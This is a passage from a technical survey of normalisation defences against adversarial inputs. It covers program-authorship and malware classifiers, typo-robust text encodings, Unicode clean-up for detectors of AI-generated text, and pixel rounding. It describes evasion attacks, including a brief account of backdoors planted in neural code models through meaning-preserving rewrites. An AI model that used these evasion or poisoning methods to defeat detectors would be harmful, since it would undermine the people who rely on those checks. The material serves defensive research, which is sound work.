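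The restriction makes detectors much less accurate. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On 40 hand-picked features, ordinary gradient-boosted trees (a standard classifier built from many small decision trees) had an AUC of 92.3%, against 76.2% for the monotone version. For neural networks, AUC fell from 89.9% to 69.0%. One likely reason is that a monotone detector that flags a small virus must also flag any large harmless program with at least as much of every feature. The ordinary network also withstood all eight attacks in the test, so the monotone network had a proof of robustness but no better measured result.

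### Combining normalisation with adversarial training

Two-way moves are good candidates for normalisation, because merging them preserves the best robust accuracy. One-way moves may be better left to adversarial training, which can weigh how common the inputs are. Wang and colleagues combine the two. The developer first picks out a reversible part of the relation and normalises it. They then train the classifier to minimise the average of

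max over attacks A of ℓ( F(A(T(x))), y )

where T covers only the reversible moves. For malware, T merged interchangeable system calls, and the adversarial training dealt with calls that the attacker adds.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best classifier under this scheme has the same robust accuracy as the best one under adversarial training alone. They start with the best adversarially trained classifier and give each equivalence group of the reversible moves a single label, chosen from those the classifier already uses in that group. If the attacker can now reach an input with a wrong label, the original classifier gave that same wrong label to some member of that input's group. The attacker could have reached that member too, so the original classifier was already failing. Like Theorem 1, this result assumes that every labelling function is available and that training finds the best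 one.

The attack used in training must be able to make reversible moves as well as one-way ones. Suppose p is the normal form of both p and q, and a one-way move leads from q to r. An attack that starts at p and uses only one-way moves won't find r, so training won't prepare the classifier for it. A real attacker would go from p to q and then to r.

A 2020 image experiment by Wang and colleagues raises a similar concern. The attacker could change each colour value slightly (ε = 4/255) and then rotate all the hues in the picture, for instance turning reds into greens. The normaliser rotated the hues back until the top-left pixel had a fixed hue. Combined with adversarial training against the small changes, it reached 54.9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training against both kinds of change. The normaliser can undo hue rotation when that is the only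 change, but if the top-left pixel is nearly grey, a tiny change to it can give it almost any hue, and the normaliser will then rotate the whole picture differently. The attack was not designed to exploit this and took only three steps per image, so 54.9% may be well above the true robust accuracy.

Normalisation also reduces the work of adversarial training. If a program makes 20 calls and each has three interchangeable versions, swapping versions alone produces about 3.5 billion variants. Normalisation reduces these to one, so the attack used in training can search over other kinds of changes instead.

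Without such help, the search can be extremely hard. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the most damaging input in a relational adversary's feasible set is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Their proof uses the standard problem of deciding whether a computer system that starts in a given state and follows given rules can ever reach a state with some property. The attacker faces the same problem if the states are inputs, the rules are the attacker's moves, and the property is misclassification. A short list of rules on n bits can connect up to 2^n states, so a route may be far too long to try step by step. The corresponding search for images with a perturbation budget is NP-hard, which is still hard but probably less so.

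An exact normaliser does not avoid this difficulty for arbitrary relations. Two inputs have the same normal form under the 2022 scheme exactly when the attacker can turn each into the other, so a fast normaliser would also be a fast test of whether the attacker can do this. Wang and colleagues argue that normalising reversible moves is never harder than finding the strongest attack, because the strongest adversarial example can serve as the normal form. But finding that example requires the true label, which the defender does not have at prediction time. In practice, normalisation is fast because designers choose relations with a simple structure, such as interchangeable calls, which need only one "or" per set.

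### Merging inputs that differ in meaning

In the cases so far, the attacked input has kept the label of the original. Ransomware with a harmless-looking pattern, for example, is still ransomware. A designer can also make the opposite mistake of merging inputs whose true labels differ. If x and z should have different labels but T(x) = T(z), no classifier applied to T's output can get both right.

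Robust accuracy, as usually defined, does not detect this mistake, because it counts the original label y as correct for every z in S(x). If the feasible set is too large and includes inputs that belong to another class, a classifier scores well by labelling those inputs y too. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argued that making a model robust to perturbations can make it more vulnerable to attacks that change the meaning of an input but not the model's prediction.

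*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) tested this with human volunteers. The paper calls the familiar kind of adversarial example sensitivity-based, because a change that should not matter alters the prediction. An invariance-based example contains a change that should matter but leaves the prediction unchanged. The images came from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each digit, the attack searched for a similar image of a different digit and moved the original towards it as far as the perturbation budget allowed. The volunteers then labelled the results.

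The automatic attack changed the digit that people saw in 21% of the images with a budget of 0.3, and in 37% with a budget of 0.4. Alterations made by hand did so in 26% and 88%, respectively. Models built to resist perturbations generally agreed with the new human labels less often than an undefended model.

One of the models came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make its prediction wrong. Measured against the labels people gave the altered images, its accuracy was 63% on the automatically altered images and 12% on the hand-made ones. (The paper's introduction gives 60% for the automatic attack.) The proof was valid, but it relied on the false assumption that an image within 0.4 of a 3, say, is always still a 3. A normaliser that mapped all images within that distance to the same normal form would make the same error.

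Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues attribute it to overly robust features in standard datasets, which predict the label but stay the same under changes large enough to alter the true label. A model that relies on these features can do well on test images, because few of them are borderline cases, and still be insensitive to differences that people consider decisive.

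An ideal measure of distance would put every input with the same label as x closer to x than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Writing a normaliser that merges exactly the inputs with the same label would be just as hard. The designer therefore has to settle for merging inputs that they know to be equivalent for an independent reason, such as a rule of the programming language.

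### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume that the designer knows the relation. Wang and colleagues make it available to both attacker and defender, arguing that nobody can formally evaluate a defence against an unknown feasible set. But people can be wrong about which changes preserve meaning, even for program code. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, applied 39 supposedly meaning-preserving changes from four published projects to C and C++ functions from open-source software. They checked up to 20 results for each change by hand and found that 23 of the 39 altered what the code did.

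One of the four projects was the authorship attack that Wang and colleagues defended against. It was written for short competition programs, so some of its changes may be safe there but fail on larger software. A normaliser that relies on an unsafe change merges programs that behave differently. The prediction remains stable, but the classifier may lose information it needs.

The relation also has to be complete, because the guarantee doesn't cover changes that the designer left out, and an attacker can still use them. The authorship attack had 42 kinds of change, and Wang and colleagues normalised 35 of them. They left out function inlining, which copies a function's code into the places that call it, because this can break other files that use the function. They also left out changes that rename functions and variables to imitate another programmer. Names are part of a programmer's style,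 so a normaliser that erased them would remove much of the evidence about who wrote the code.

Finally, the normaliser has to be exact, meaning that it gives every member of an equivalence group the same result. The program-code normaliser gives each program a score, such as its number of "for" loops plus its number of old-style printing commands, and applies changes that lower the score until none is left. Each change is reversible, so the result stays in the program's equivalence group. But two members of the same group could end at different results, just as different ways of removing junk instructions left different versions of the same virus. An attacker who finds such a pair can change what the classifier receives without leaving the group, and the prediction then depends on F again.

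## Normal forms for programs and text

Searching a whole equivalence group for its normal form is impractical when the group contains billions of variants, so Wang and colleagues use a greedy method. It applies rewrites that lower a program's score until no such rewrite remains. Their experiments measure how well this works on code and how much it reduces accuracy.

### Lowering a score step by step

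The score is the total count of 16 syntactic features, which describe how a program is written rather than what it does. They include "for" loops, old-style printing commands, "if" statements that test several conditions at once, unused functions, and numbers stored in anything smaller than the largest available type. For each feature, Wang and colleagues kept the attacker's rewrites that lower the count and discarded those that raise it. For example, the normaliser may turn "for" loops into "while" loops, but not the reverse.

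Take a short program that checks whether a list contains the number 7:

```
bool found = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] == 7) found = 1;
printf("%d", found);
```

An attacker rewrites it in three steps and ends with this version:

```
bool found = false;
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] == 7) found = true;
    i++;
}
cout << found;
```

The table counts only the three features involved.

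| Version | "for" loops | printf commands | "true" and "false" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| After for-to-while | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After printf-to-cout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 0/1-to-false/true | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The normaliser converts both the original and the attacker's final program to the third version, so the classifier receives the same code in both cases. In the original, it replaces the loop and the printing command. In the attacker's program, it changes "false" back to 0 and "true" back to 1.

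The procedure has to stop because the score is a whole number that cannot fall below zero. If each rewrite lowers it by one, a program with a score of 40 needs at most 40 rewrites. A normaliser that could also turn "while" back into "for" might alternate between the two forever.

This argument requires every rewrite to lower the total, not just the feature it targets. In the example, changing the loop moved the declaration of i outside it, and Wang and colleagues also list loop variables declared outside their loops. If the count includes such variables for "while" loops, the total stays the same. A designer could fix this by counting each "for" loop twice.

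Wang and colleagues state that the attacker can reverse every rewrite the normaliser uses, which would keep each program inside its equivalence group. However, their table lists no move that reverses deleting an unused function or enlarging a number's type. Normalising these changes is still safe against the attacker, but it merges programs linked only by one-way moves, so the theorem that merging equivalence groups preserves the best robust accuracy no longer applies. For example, deleting unused functions removes a clue that might help to identify the programmer.

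### Identifying the author of a program

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,632 C++ files from Google Code Jam, a programming competition, written by 204 programmers who had each solved the same eight problems. The models trained on solutions to seven problems and then predicted who wrote each solution to the eighth, so a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time. The results below are averages over eight runs, each with a different test problem.

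The two models were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. The attacker used a tree search, guided by the model's scores, to try sequences of rewrites. An adaptive attacker ran the normaliser on each candidate before looking at the score. The stronger version of this attacker could also use the seven changes the normaliser did not cover.

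| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacker unaware of the normaliser | Adaptive, 35 covered changes | Adaptive, all 42 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised LSTM | 78.7 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 49.9 |
| Normalised random forest | 76.1 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 37.3 |
| Adversarially trained LSTM | 76.7 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Undefended LSTM | 88.4 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 0.9 |
| Undefended random forest | 90.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 1.0 |

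Normalisation lowers the LSTM's accuracy on clean files by almost 10 points because it removes habits, such as preferring "for" loops, that help to identify an author. At these rates, the normalised LSTM makes fewer mistakes overall than the undefended one if more than about 16% of files have been attacked.

An exact normaliser would have made the 35 covered changes useless, and accuracy against the first adaptive attacker would have stayed at 78.7%. The drop to 71.2% means that for about 7.5% of the files, the search found a variant that the greedy procedure brought to a different form from the original. The seven uncovered changes (function inlining and the imitation of names) lowered the normalised LSTM's accuracy by a further 21 points, to about 50%, against an attacker who reduced the undefended LSTM's accuracy to 0.9%. All the accuracies measured under attack are upper bounds on robust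 accuracy.

Adversarial training did much worse, mainly because the attack was slow. Creating each attacked example requires rewriting source code, and this step runs on CPUs instead of the GPUs that speed up most training. Wang and colleagues cut the maximum search depth from 25 to 5 and the random trials per step from 50 to 10, and generated new attacked examples only once per pass through the data. Training still took more than 20 days on a 72-core server. The undefended models needed less than 12 hours, and normalisation added less than 12 more.

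The adversarially trained LSTM reached about 60% accuracy against the weakened attack used in its training, but only 30.8% against the full attack. A developer with far more computing power might narrow the gap. The normaliser has the advantage that, as long as it brings every variant to the same form, its protection does not depend on which search the attacker uses.

### Malware detectors

In the malware experiment, Wang and colleagues described each program more simply, as a list of zeros and ones showing which of 22,761 API calls (requests to functions in shared libraries) it used. They made these lists for 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs. The detector received the lists, and the attacks altered the lists rather than working program files.

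To find interchangeable calls, Wang and colleagues looked for four patterns in their names:

- the same name in different libraries, such as the copying function memcpy, which several versions of a Windows library contain
- names that differ only by "Ex", which marks an extended version
- names that differ only by "A" or "W", which mark versions for different character sets
- names that differ only by "_s", which marks a secure version

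This gave nearly 2,000 groups. About 500 of them had more than two calls, and the largest had 23. The normaliser merged each group into one bit with the "or" rule. That bit doesn't depend on the order of operations, so this normaliser is exact for the listed substitutions, unlike the greedy one for source code.

The attacker could swap calls within a group and add any other calls. The combined scheme used normalisation against the swaps and adversarial training against the additions. Wang and colleagues counted a malicious program as missed if any of three attack algorithms got it past the detector.

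| Detector | Malware missed, no attack (%) | Malware missed under attack (%) | Harmless programs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 5.0 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Adversarial training against swaps and additions | 5.8 | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| Adversarial training against additions only | 6.4 | 89.9 | 10.7 |
| Undefended | 6.2 | 100 | 10.0 |

Most of the successful attacks on the second detector came from an algorithm that searches for the best combination of calls within each group, which was too slow to include in training. The first detector did not need training against this algorithm, because changing the combination of calls within a group does not change its input. It still relies on adversarial training to resist added calls, and a better search for additions might raise the 5.5%.

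All four detectors flagged at least 10% of harmless programs. Developers usually aim for less than 0.1% to 1%, according to *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a paper on another defence for malware detectors. Raising the threshold far enough to meet that standard would make the detectors miss more malware. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the relative value of normalisation than of how well a usable product would perform.

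### Changes of hue

By comparison, in their 2020 experiment on images, Wang and colleagues treated hue changes as harmless because people recognise most objects by shape. The attacker made small changes to the pixels, then tried 20 evenly spaced hue rotations on each picture.

A network trained only against the small changes fell from 78.6% accuracy on clean inputs to 28.5% under this attack. Adding the normaliser raised accuracy under attack to 54.9%, about 5 points higher than training against both kinds of change. Clean accuracy was almost the same for these two methods, at 73.4% with the normaliser and 73.7% with training against both.

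This is a small gain compared with 40 points for the authorship LSTM and 22 for the malware detector, probably because training can cover all 20 hues but not every rewrite of a program. Normalisation helps most when the attacker has too many possible changes to search, but those changes are simple to undo.

### What a list of rewrites cannot undo

No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so any practical list of rewrites covers only some of the equivalences. In the malware experiment, for example, the name patterns match different versions of one function but miss two functions with unrelated names that do the same job. An attacker who knows of such a pair can swap one for the other, and the normaliser will leave the change in place.

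Compiled programs are harder to normalise than source code because the normaliser has to work out which bytes in the file are instructions and in what order the computer will follow them. Huang and colleagues mention a published attack that moves pieces of code to a new part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. They argue that normalisation cannot fully undo this attack because the rewritten code can contain opaque predicates, which are conditions whose outcome the attacker knows in advance but an analyst would have to deduce. Deducing the outcome is NP-hard, and a normaliser cannot safely remove a branch unless it can tell that the branch never runs.

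Reported results for normalising compiled malware are well short of perfect. *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (2014), a survey, describes a general normaliser that stores known disguises as small state machines and reaches a detection rate of up to 81%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Threat Detection and Protection* (2022) describes a normaliser that learned to undo disguises by trial and error and helped a classifier catch 60% of the variants it had previously missed. However, a learned normaliser comes with no proof that it returns one form for each group.

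Huang and colleagues take a different approach that needs no list of equivalences. Their system makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability p, and lets a classifier vote on the copies. Suppose the winning label receives a share μ of the votes, and the attacker then edits r bytes. In a fraction p^r of the copies, the system deletes all the edited bytes, so the edits make no difference there. The winning share after the attack is therefore at least

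μ − 1 + p^r

and the prediction is safe as long as this is at least one half. With p = 99.5% and 128 edited bytes, p^r is about 0.53, so the label needs roughly 97% of the original votes. At this setting, the system labelled 91% of test files correctly with a guarantee against any 128 edits. The system can only estimate μ from a sample of copies, so each guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%.

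A normaliser undoes any number of the changes on its list but offers no protection against others. Random deletion guarantees protection against any insertion, deletion or replacement of bytes, but only up to a small number of edits. The code-moving attack typically edits about 17,000 bytes, far more than the guarantee covers. In tests on one dataset with a milder deletion rate of 97%, the attack got 56.7% of malicious files past the smoothed detector and 73.8% past the undefended one. Two attacks that insert or alter large amounts of data sometimes did better against the smoothed detector than against the undefended one.

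Recent work on models that read source code also suggests that a normaliser helps only when its rewrites match the attacker's. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples with a particular pattern in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves whenever that pattern appears. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) used meaning-preserving rewrites as the pattern and tested whether putting all training code into a fixed style would remove it. This defence had very limited success. It could partly help when the imposed style overlapped with the planted pattern, but the defender does not normally know the pattern.

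More capable models still have this problem. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that AI agents looking for security flaws were easily confused by rewrites that resemble ordinary code. The rewrites are meant to protect the code's owner from unauthorised scanning. Other AI agents produced them using patterns extracted from existing code, so a normaliser had no fixed list to work through. The paper calls for stronger countermeasures than telling the scanning agent about the rewrites. It used tests to confirm that the rewritten programs still worked, but tests can miss rare changes in behaviour.

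### Words and their typos

Text has no formal rules that specify which changes preserve meaning, but a designer can define a limited set of changes and merge the inputs that those changes connect. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) does this for typos. The attacker may edit each word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but must keep the first and last letters the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under these rules.

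Different words can share a typo. An attacker can turn "at" into "aut" by inserting a "u", and "aunt" into "aut" by deleting the "n". A map that receives only "aut" must give it the same code whichever word the writer meant. If the map gives "at" and "aunt" different codes, an attacker can therefore change the code of at least one of them.

Jones and colleagues took the 100,000 most frequent words, linked every two that share a typo, and gave all the words in each connected component the same code. This applies the connected-component normaliser from Wang and colleagues' 2020 paper to words. It makes the codes extremely stable, but long chains can join words that have little in common. For example, "at" and "about" share no typo, but they get the same code because each shares one with "abet".

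Their second method balances stability against fidelity, meaning how well the codes preserve the differences between words. It groups words into clusters and scores the result with

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. With ρ(w) for the frequency of word w, the two terms are

Stab = − sum over words of ρ(w) · (number of codes that w and its typos can receive)

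Fid = − sum over words of ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − m(w)‖²

Here v(w) is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for w, and m(w) is the average of these lists over the words in its cluster, weighted by frequency. A word in a cluster of its own loses no fidelity. Under the formula, merging two such words with frequencies a and b lowers fidelity by 2ab/(a + b). Merging a common word with a rare one therefore lowers fidelity much less than merging two common words.

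Suppose "at" has a frequency of 0.005, "about" 0.002 and "abet" 0.00001, and take γ = 0.3, the value Jones and colleagues chose. Merging "abet" with "at" leaves an attacker one fewer possible code for "abet". That improves stability by 0.00001, or 0.000007 after weighting. The weighted loss of fidelity is about 0.000006, so the merge raises Φ slightly. Adding "about" to the cluster would improve stability by the same amount, but the weighted loss of fidelity would be about 0.0009, so the method keeps "at" and "about" in separate clusters. The method starts with every word in its own cluster, repeatedly makes the merge that raises Φ most, and stops when no merge raises it.

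Once the clusters are fixed, the map handles each word separately. It replaces a known word with the most frequent member of its cluster. It treats a typo as the most frequent word that could have produced it, and replaces anything else with a placeholder. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on the mapped text and can reuse the same map for other tasks.

This design lets researchers calculate robust accuracy exactly. If eight words in a ten-word sentence have one possible code each and the other two have two, the attacker can produce only four different inputs to the classifier, however many misspellings exist, and a program can check all four. With the balanced clusters, 66% of the film reviews in one test had only one possible encoding, as did 25% of the examples in the least stable task. In the 0.009% of cases with more than 10,000 encodings, Jones and colleagues assumed that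 the attacker would succeed.

They compared their maps with a spelling corrector on six language tasks, and all the systems used the language model BERT as the classifier. Exact robust accuracy was too hard to compute for the first three.

| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under a search attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 6.6 | |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | |
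| Spelling corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | |
| Connected components and BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Balanced clusters and BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The corrector tries to recover the original word. It may succeed for most misspellings of a word, but an attacker needs only one that it gets wrong. The clusters only need to give the word and its typos the same code, which makes them far more robust than the corrector, with only about 2 points less clean accuracy. The search attack missed some successful changes, so its figures are slightly higher than the exact ones.

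With this defence, clean accuracy is on average 10 points lower than with BERT alone. On RTE, a two-way task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, robust accuracy was 49.8%, no better than random guessing. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to a word's first or last letter, added sentences or rearranged grammar. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to synonyms but consider insertions and rearrangements harder. They also point out that their map ignores context, which a reader would use to tell whether "aut" meant "at" or "aunt".

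### Unicode and look-alike characters

Some changes to text are invisible to readers because the same visible text can be stored as different sequences of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The letter Å, for example, can be a single code point or a plain A followed by a code point for the ring.

Unicode defines four normal forms to deal with this. NFC combines such pairs into single characters where it can, and NFD splits them apart. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace stylistic variants, such as a Gothic-style T, with their plain equivalents. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on text collections in linguistics, explains the two kinds of equivalence behind these forms. Canonically equivalent sequences should always look and behave the same, while compatible ones share a meaning but may look different. The Unicode standard lists these equivalences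 in full, so each form is an exact normaliser for the changes it covers.

None of the four forms merges characters that only look alike. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" usually look identical on screen, but they belong to different alphabets and keep separate code points, as *Stringalign* (2026) explains for such pairs in general. Unicode publishes lists of these characters, but a designer who wants to merge them has to add a table that maps one to the other. Invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, also need a separate step.

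Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested such a combination on nine detectors of AI-generated text. They stripped zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, collapsed repeated spaces and applied NFKC. After an attack with zero-width characters, these steps restored 97% of the documents exactly, and every detector returned to normal performance. After an attack with look-alike characters, detection rates recovered to between 86% and 104% of their original values.

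Normalisation also protected human writers from false flags. One detector, set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, flagged 98.5% of them once they contained zero-width characters. After normalisation, it flagged 1% again.

A larger table of look-alikes, Unicode's full list, did worse. It replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the small table, but detection did not recover, and four of the nine detectors flagged more unaltered human texts. The list probably also rewrites characters found in ordinary text, which would be another case of merging too much. The small table left more than a third of the substituted characters in place, and Shill and Nandi did not test an attacker who knew the table and used only look-alikes missing from it. Their recovery rates may therefore not hold against an adaptive attack.

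In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector should also train on normalised text, as normalise-and-predict requires. The training data included attacked copies of many documents. The table gives the share of AI-generated texts detected when the detector may flag 1% of human-written ones.

| Training text | Test text normalised (%) | Test text left raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
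| Normalised | 94.52 | 79.48 |
| Raw | 96.57 | 93.78 |

Normalising the training text turned 35.4% of the examples from one source into duplicates, which the developers then discarded. Mady and colleagues conclude that this removed useful training against attacks, and that a detector should train on raw text and normalise only at test time. This approach beat normalising both the training and test text by about 2 points, and by 7 points in a version of the detector with additional hand-designed features. The largest loss came from training on normalised text and testing on raw text, which exposed the detector to characters absent from its training data.

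This result does not carry over easily to programs. Normalised English still looks like ordinary English, so a detector trained on raw text can handle it. A program in normal form may look nothing like what its author would write, so a classifier trained on the original files might do poorly on it.

The benefit in Mady and colleagues' test came almost entirely from two of the twelve kinds of attack. Detection rose from 11.05% to 96.98% for texts with look-alike characters, and from 1.12% to 96.98% for texts with zero-width spaces. It barely changed for attacks that alter the wording.

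Synonym replacement is the clearest example of a change that the clean-up leaves in place. In Shill and Nandi's tests, replacing about a fifth of the words lowered the detection rate of Binoculars, one of the stronger detectors, from 74% to 30%, and the clean-up reversed none of the replacements. A designer could merge synonyms into clusters, as Jones and colleagues did with typos, but this would also remove much of the evidence used by Binoculars and similar detectors, which measure how predictable the choice of words is.

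## Small perturbations and the limits of rounding

The normalisers for programs and text undo changes from a list, and applying those changes repeatedly cannot turn every program into every other. But a series of small changes to pixel values can turn any image into any other. A map that gave every image the same normal form as all its near neighbours would therefore give all images the same normal form, making it useless for classification.

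To prove this, scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that T(z) = T(x) whenever no coordinate of z differs from that of x by more than ε. Take any two images a and b and a whole number n of at least 1/ε. The images

x_k = a + (k/n)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, n

lead from a to b in n equal steps. No coordinate changes by more than 1/n in one step, and 1/n is at most ε, so T(x_0) = T(x_1) = … = T(x_n). Therefore T(a) = T(b) for every a and b, which means that T is constant. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it takes only 32 steps to get from an all-black image to an all-white one.

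But the attacker here takes only one step, starting from a real input. Most images along the chain are blends, such as a dog fading into a ship, that few people would submit. A useful map must have boundaries, where images on either side get different normal forms, but these do no harm if real inputs lie more than ε away from them.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundaries with single-pixel images. One class has values near 0.6 and the other has values near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 sends both classes to 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. The codebook, the list of values that the map may return, should instead be {0.6, 1}, with the boundary between the two values at 0.8. If the values in each class stay within 0.05 of 0.6 or 1, the map removes any change smaller than 0.15.

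Rounding enlarges a small change that crosses a boundary. If the codebook is {0, 1}, 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 1. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns that a badly built map of this kind may enlarge the perturbation.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed rounding pixel values as a defence, called bit-depth reduction. Images normally store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. To reduce this to i bits, the defence takes the value on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, only 0 and 1 remain.

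On the MNIST digits, one-bit rounding lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33% and raised average accuracy under ten attacks from 13.0% to 62.7%. Xu and colleagues point out that a change of 0.30 cannot push a pixel across 0.5 if the pixel starts below 0.20 or above 0.80. Rounding gave no protection against one attack, which changes a few pixels by large amounts. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood raised accuracy against that attack from 0% to about 60%.

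None of these attackers knew about the map, and Xu and colleagues advised against using it alone. An attacker who knew about one-bit rounding could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. People would see plain grey, but the classifier would receive any black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

"Feature Squeezing" uses normalisation to detect adversarial examples. The system runs the classifier on both the original image and a normalised, or "squeezed", copy, and rejects the input if the predicted probabilities differ too much. It caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10, while rejecting 4% to 5% of clean images.

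Warren He and colleagues then designed an attack that fools the classifier while keeping the two predictions close. It succeeded on 68% of MNIST images when it could change pixels without limit, though often by making the digit unrecognisable. When Xu and colleagues trimmed the changes to at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. This result probably overstates the detector's strength, because an attack that searched within the limit from the start might find changes that trimming misses.

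### Rounding against attackers who know about it

Chen and colleagues tested rounding as a pre-processing defence against white-box attacks. With k levels, their map is

T(x)[i] = ⌊(k − 1) · x[i] + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where x[i] is one colour value and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With k = 2 the map returns 0 or 1, and with k = 8 it returns the nearest multiple of 1/7. Since rounding has no useful gradient, they attacked it with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation of the map when computing gradients.

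The table shows their results for normally trained classifiers, except in the last two columns, where they trained the classifiers further on rounded images, as in normalise-and-predict. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and budget | Levels | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Clean, retrained (%) | Under attack, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
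| MNIST, 0.3 | 256 (no rounding) | 99.17 | 0.00 | | |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 | 98.76 | 75.39 | 99.09 | 80.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 256 (no rounding) | 91.18 | 0.00 | | |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 2 | 77.18 | 38.07 | 86.44 | 41.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 256 (no rounding) | 95.01 | 4.20 | | |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16 | 92.71 | 6.72 | 94.22 | 13.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 83.66 | 9.12 | 92.27 | 28.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 38.30 | 18.05 | 80.38 | 46.44 |

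Without retraining, rounding pixels to two levels on MNIST raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39% and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, rounding to eight levels raises accuracy under attack only from 4.20% to 9.12% and lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, even though the perturbation budget is about 38 times smaller.

With eight levels and a budget of 2/255, an attacker on CIFAR-10 can push 28 of the 256 possible colour values across a rounding boundary. If values were spread evenly, the attacker could change about 336 of the 3,072 numbers in an image this way. Each crossing changes the rounded number by about 36/255, which is 18 times the budget.

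Retraining helps more on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training does better still. An adversarially trained classifier without rounding had 45.50% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 and 87.25% on clean images. The retrained two-level classifier was about as accurate under attack only when the changes were a quarter of that size, and its clean accuracy was 7 points lower. Adding eight-level rounding to the adversarially trained classifier raised its accuracy under attack by just 1.3 points.

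The retrained figures may also be too high. In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) retrained an MNIST classifier behind a similar two-value codebook, and it kept 79.79% accuracy under a BPDA attack. Under Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradients, accuracy fell to 1.6% on a sample of 500 images. Without retraining, the classifier kept 78%, so the 75.39% in the table looks more trustworthy than the 80.91%.

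### Fitting the codebook to the data

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on which pixel values occur in the images, so Chen and colleagues also built codebooks from the training images. One method counts how often each value occurs, adds the most common one to the codebook, discards all pixels within a distance r of it, and repeats this k times. Another, k-medoids, searches for k pixel values that minimise the total distance between the pixels and their nearest codewords. In colour photographs, each codeword is a whole colour rather than a single red, green or blue value.

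The codewords need to be far apart, so that a small change cannot turn one into another. But every real pixel needs a codeword close by, or the image loses information that the classifier needs. On Fashion-MNIST, k-medoids balanced these needs better than plain rounding, raising accuracy under attack from 38.07% to 48.44% and clean accuracy from 77.18% to 82.45%.

On CIFAR-10, no number of colours gave high accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With 300 colours chosen by frequency, a normally trained classifier scored 91.30% on clean images and 7.60% under attack. Reducing the number to 50 raised accuracy under attack to only 12.50% and lowered clean accuracy to 67.70%. With adversarial training on the discretised images, accuracy under attack came close to 100% on the training images but stayed below 50% on test images.

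The difference comes from how the pixel values cluster. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or almost white, so 0 and 1 represent them well and few pixels lie near the boundary. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours with no clear gaps between them. These colours are densest near grey, so the frequency method picks many of its codewords there. This leaves vivid colours poorly represented, and an attacker can still push many pixels from one codeword to another.

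### When rounding provably works

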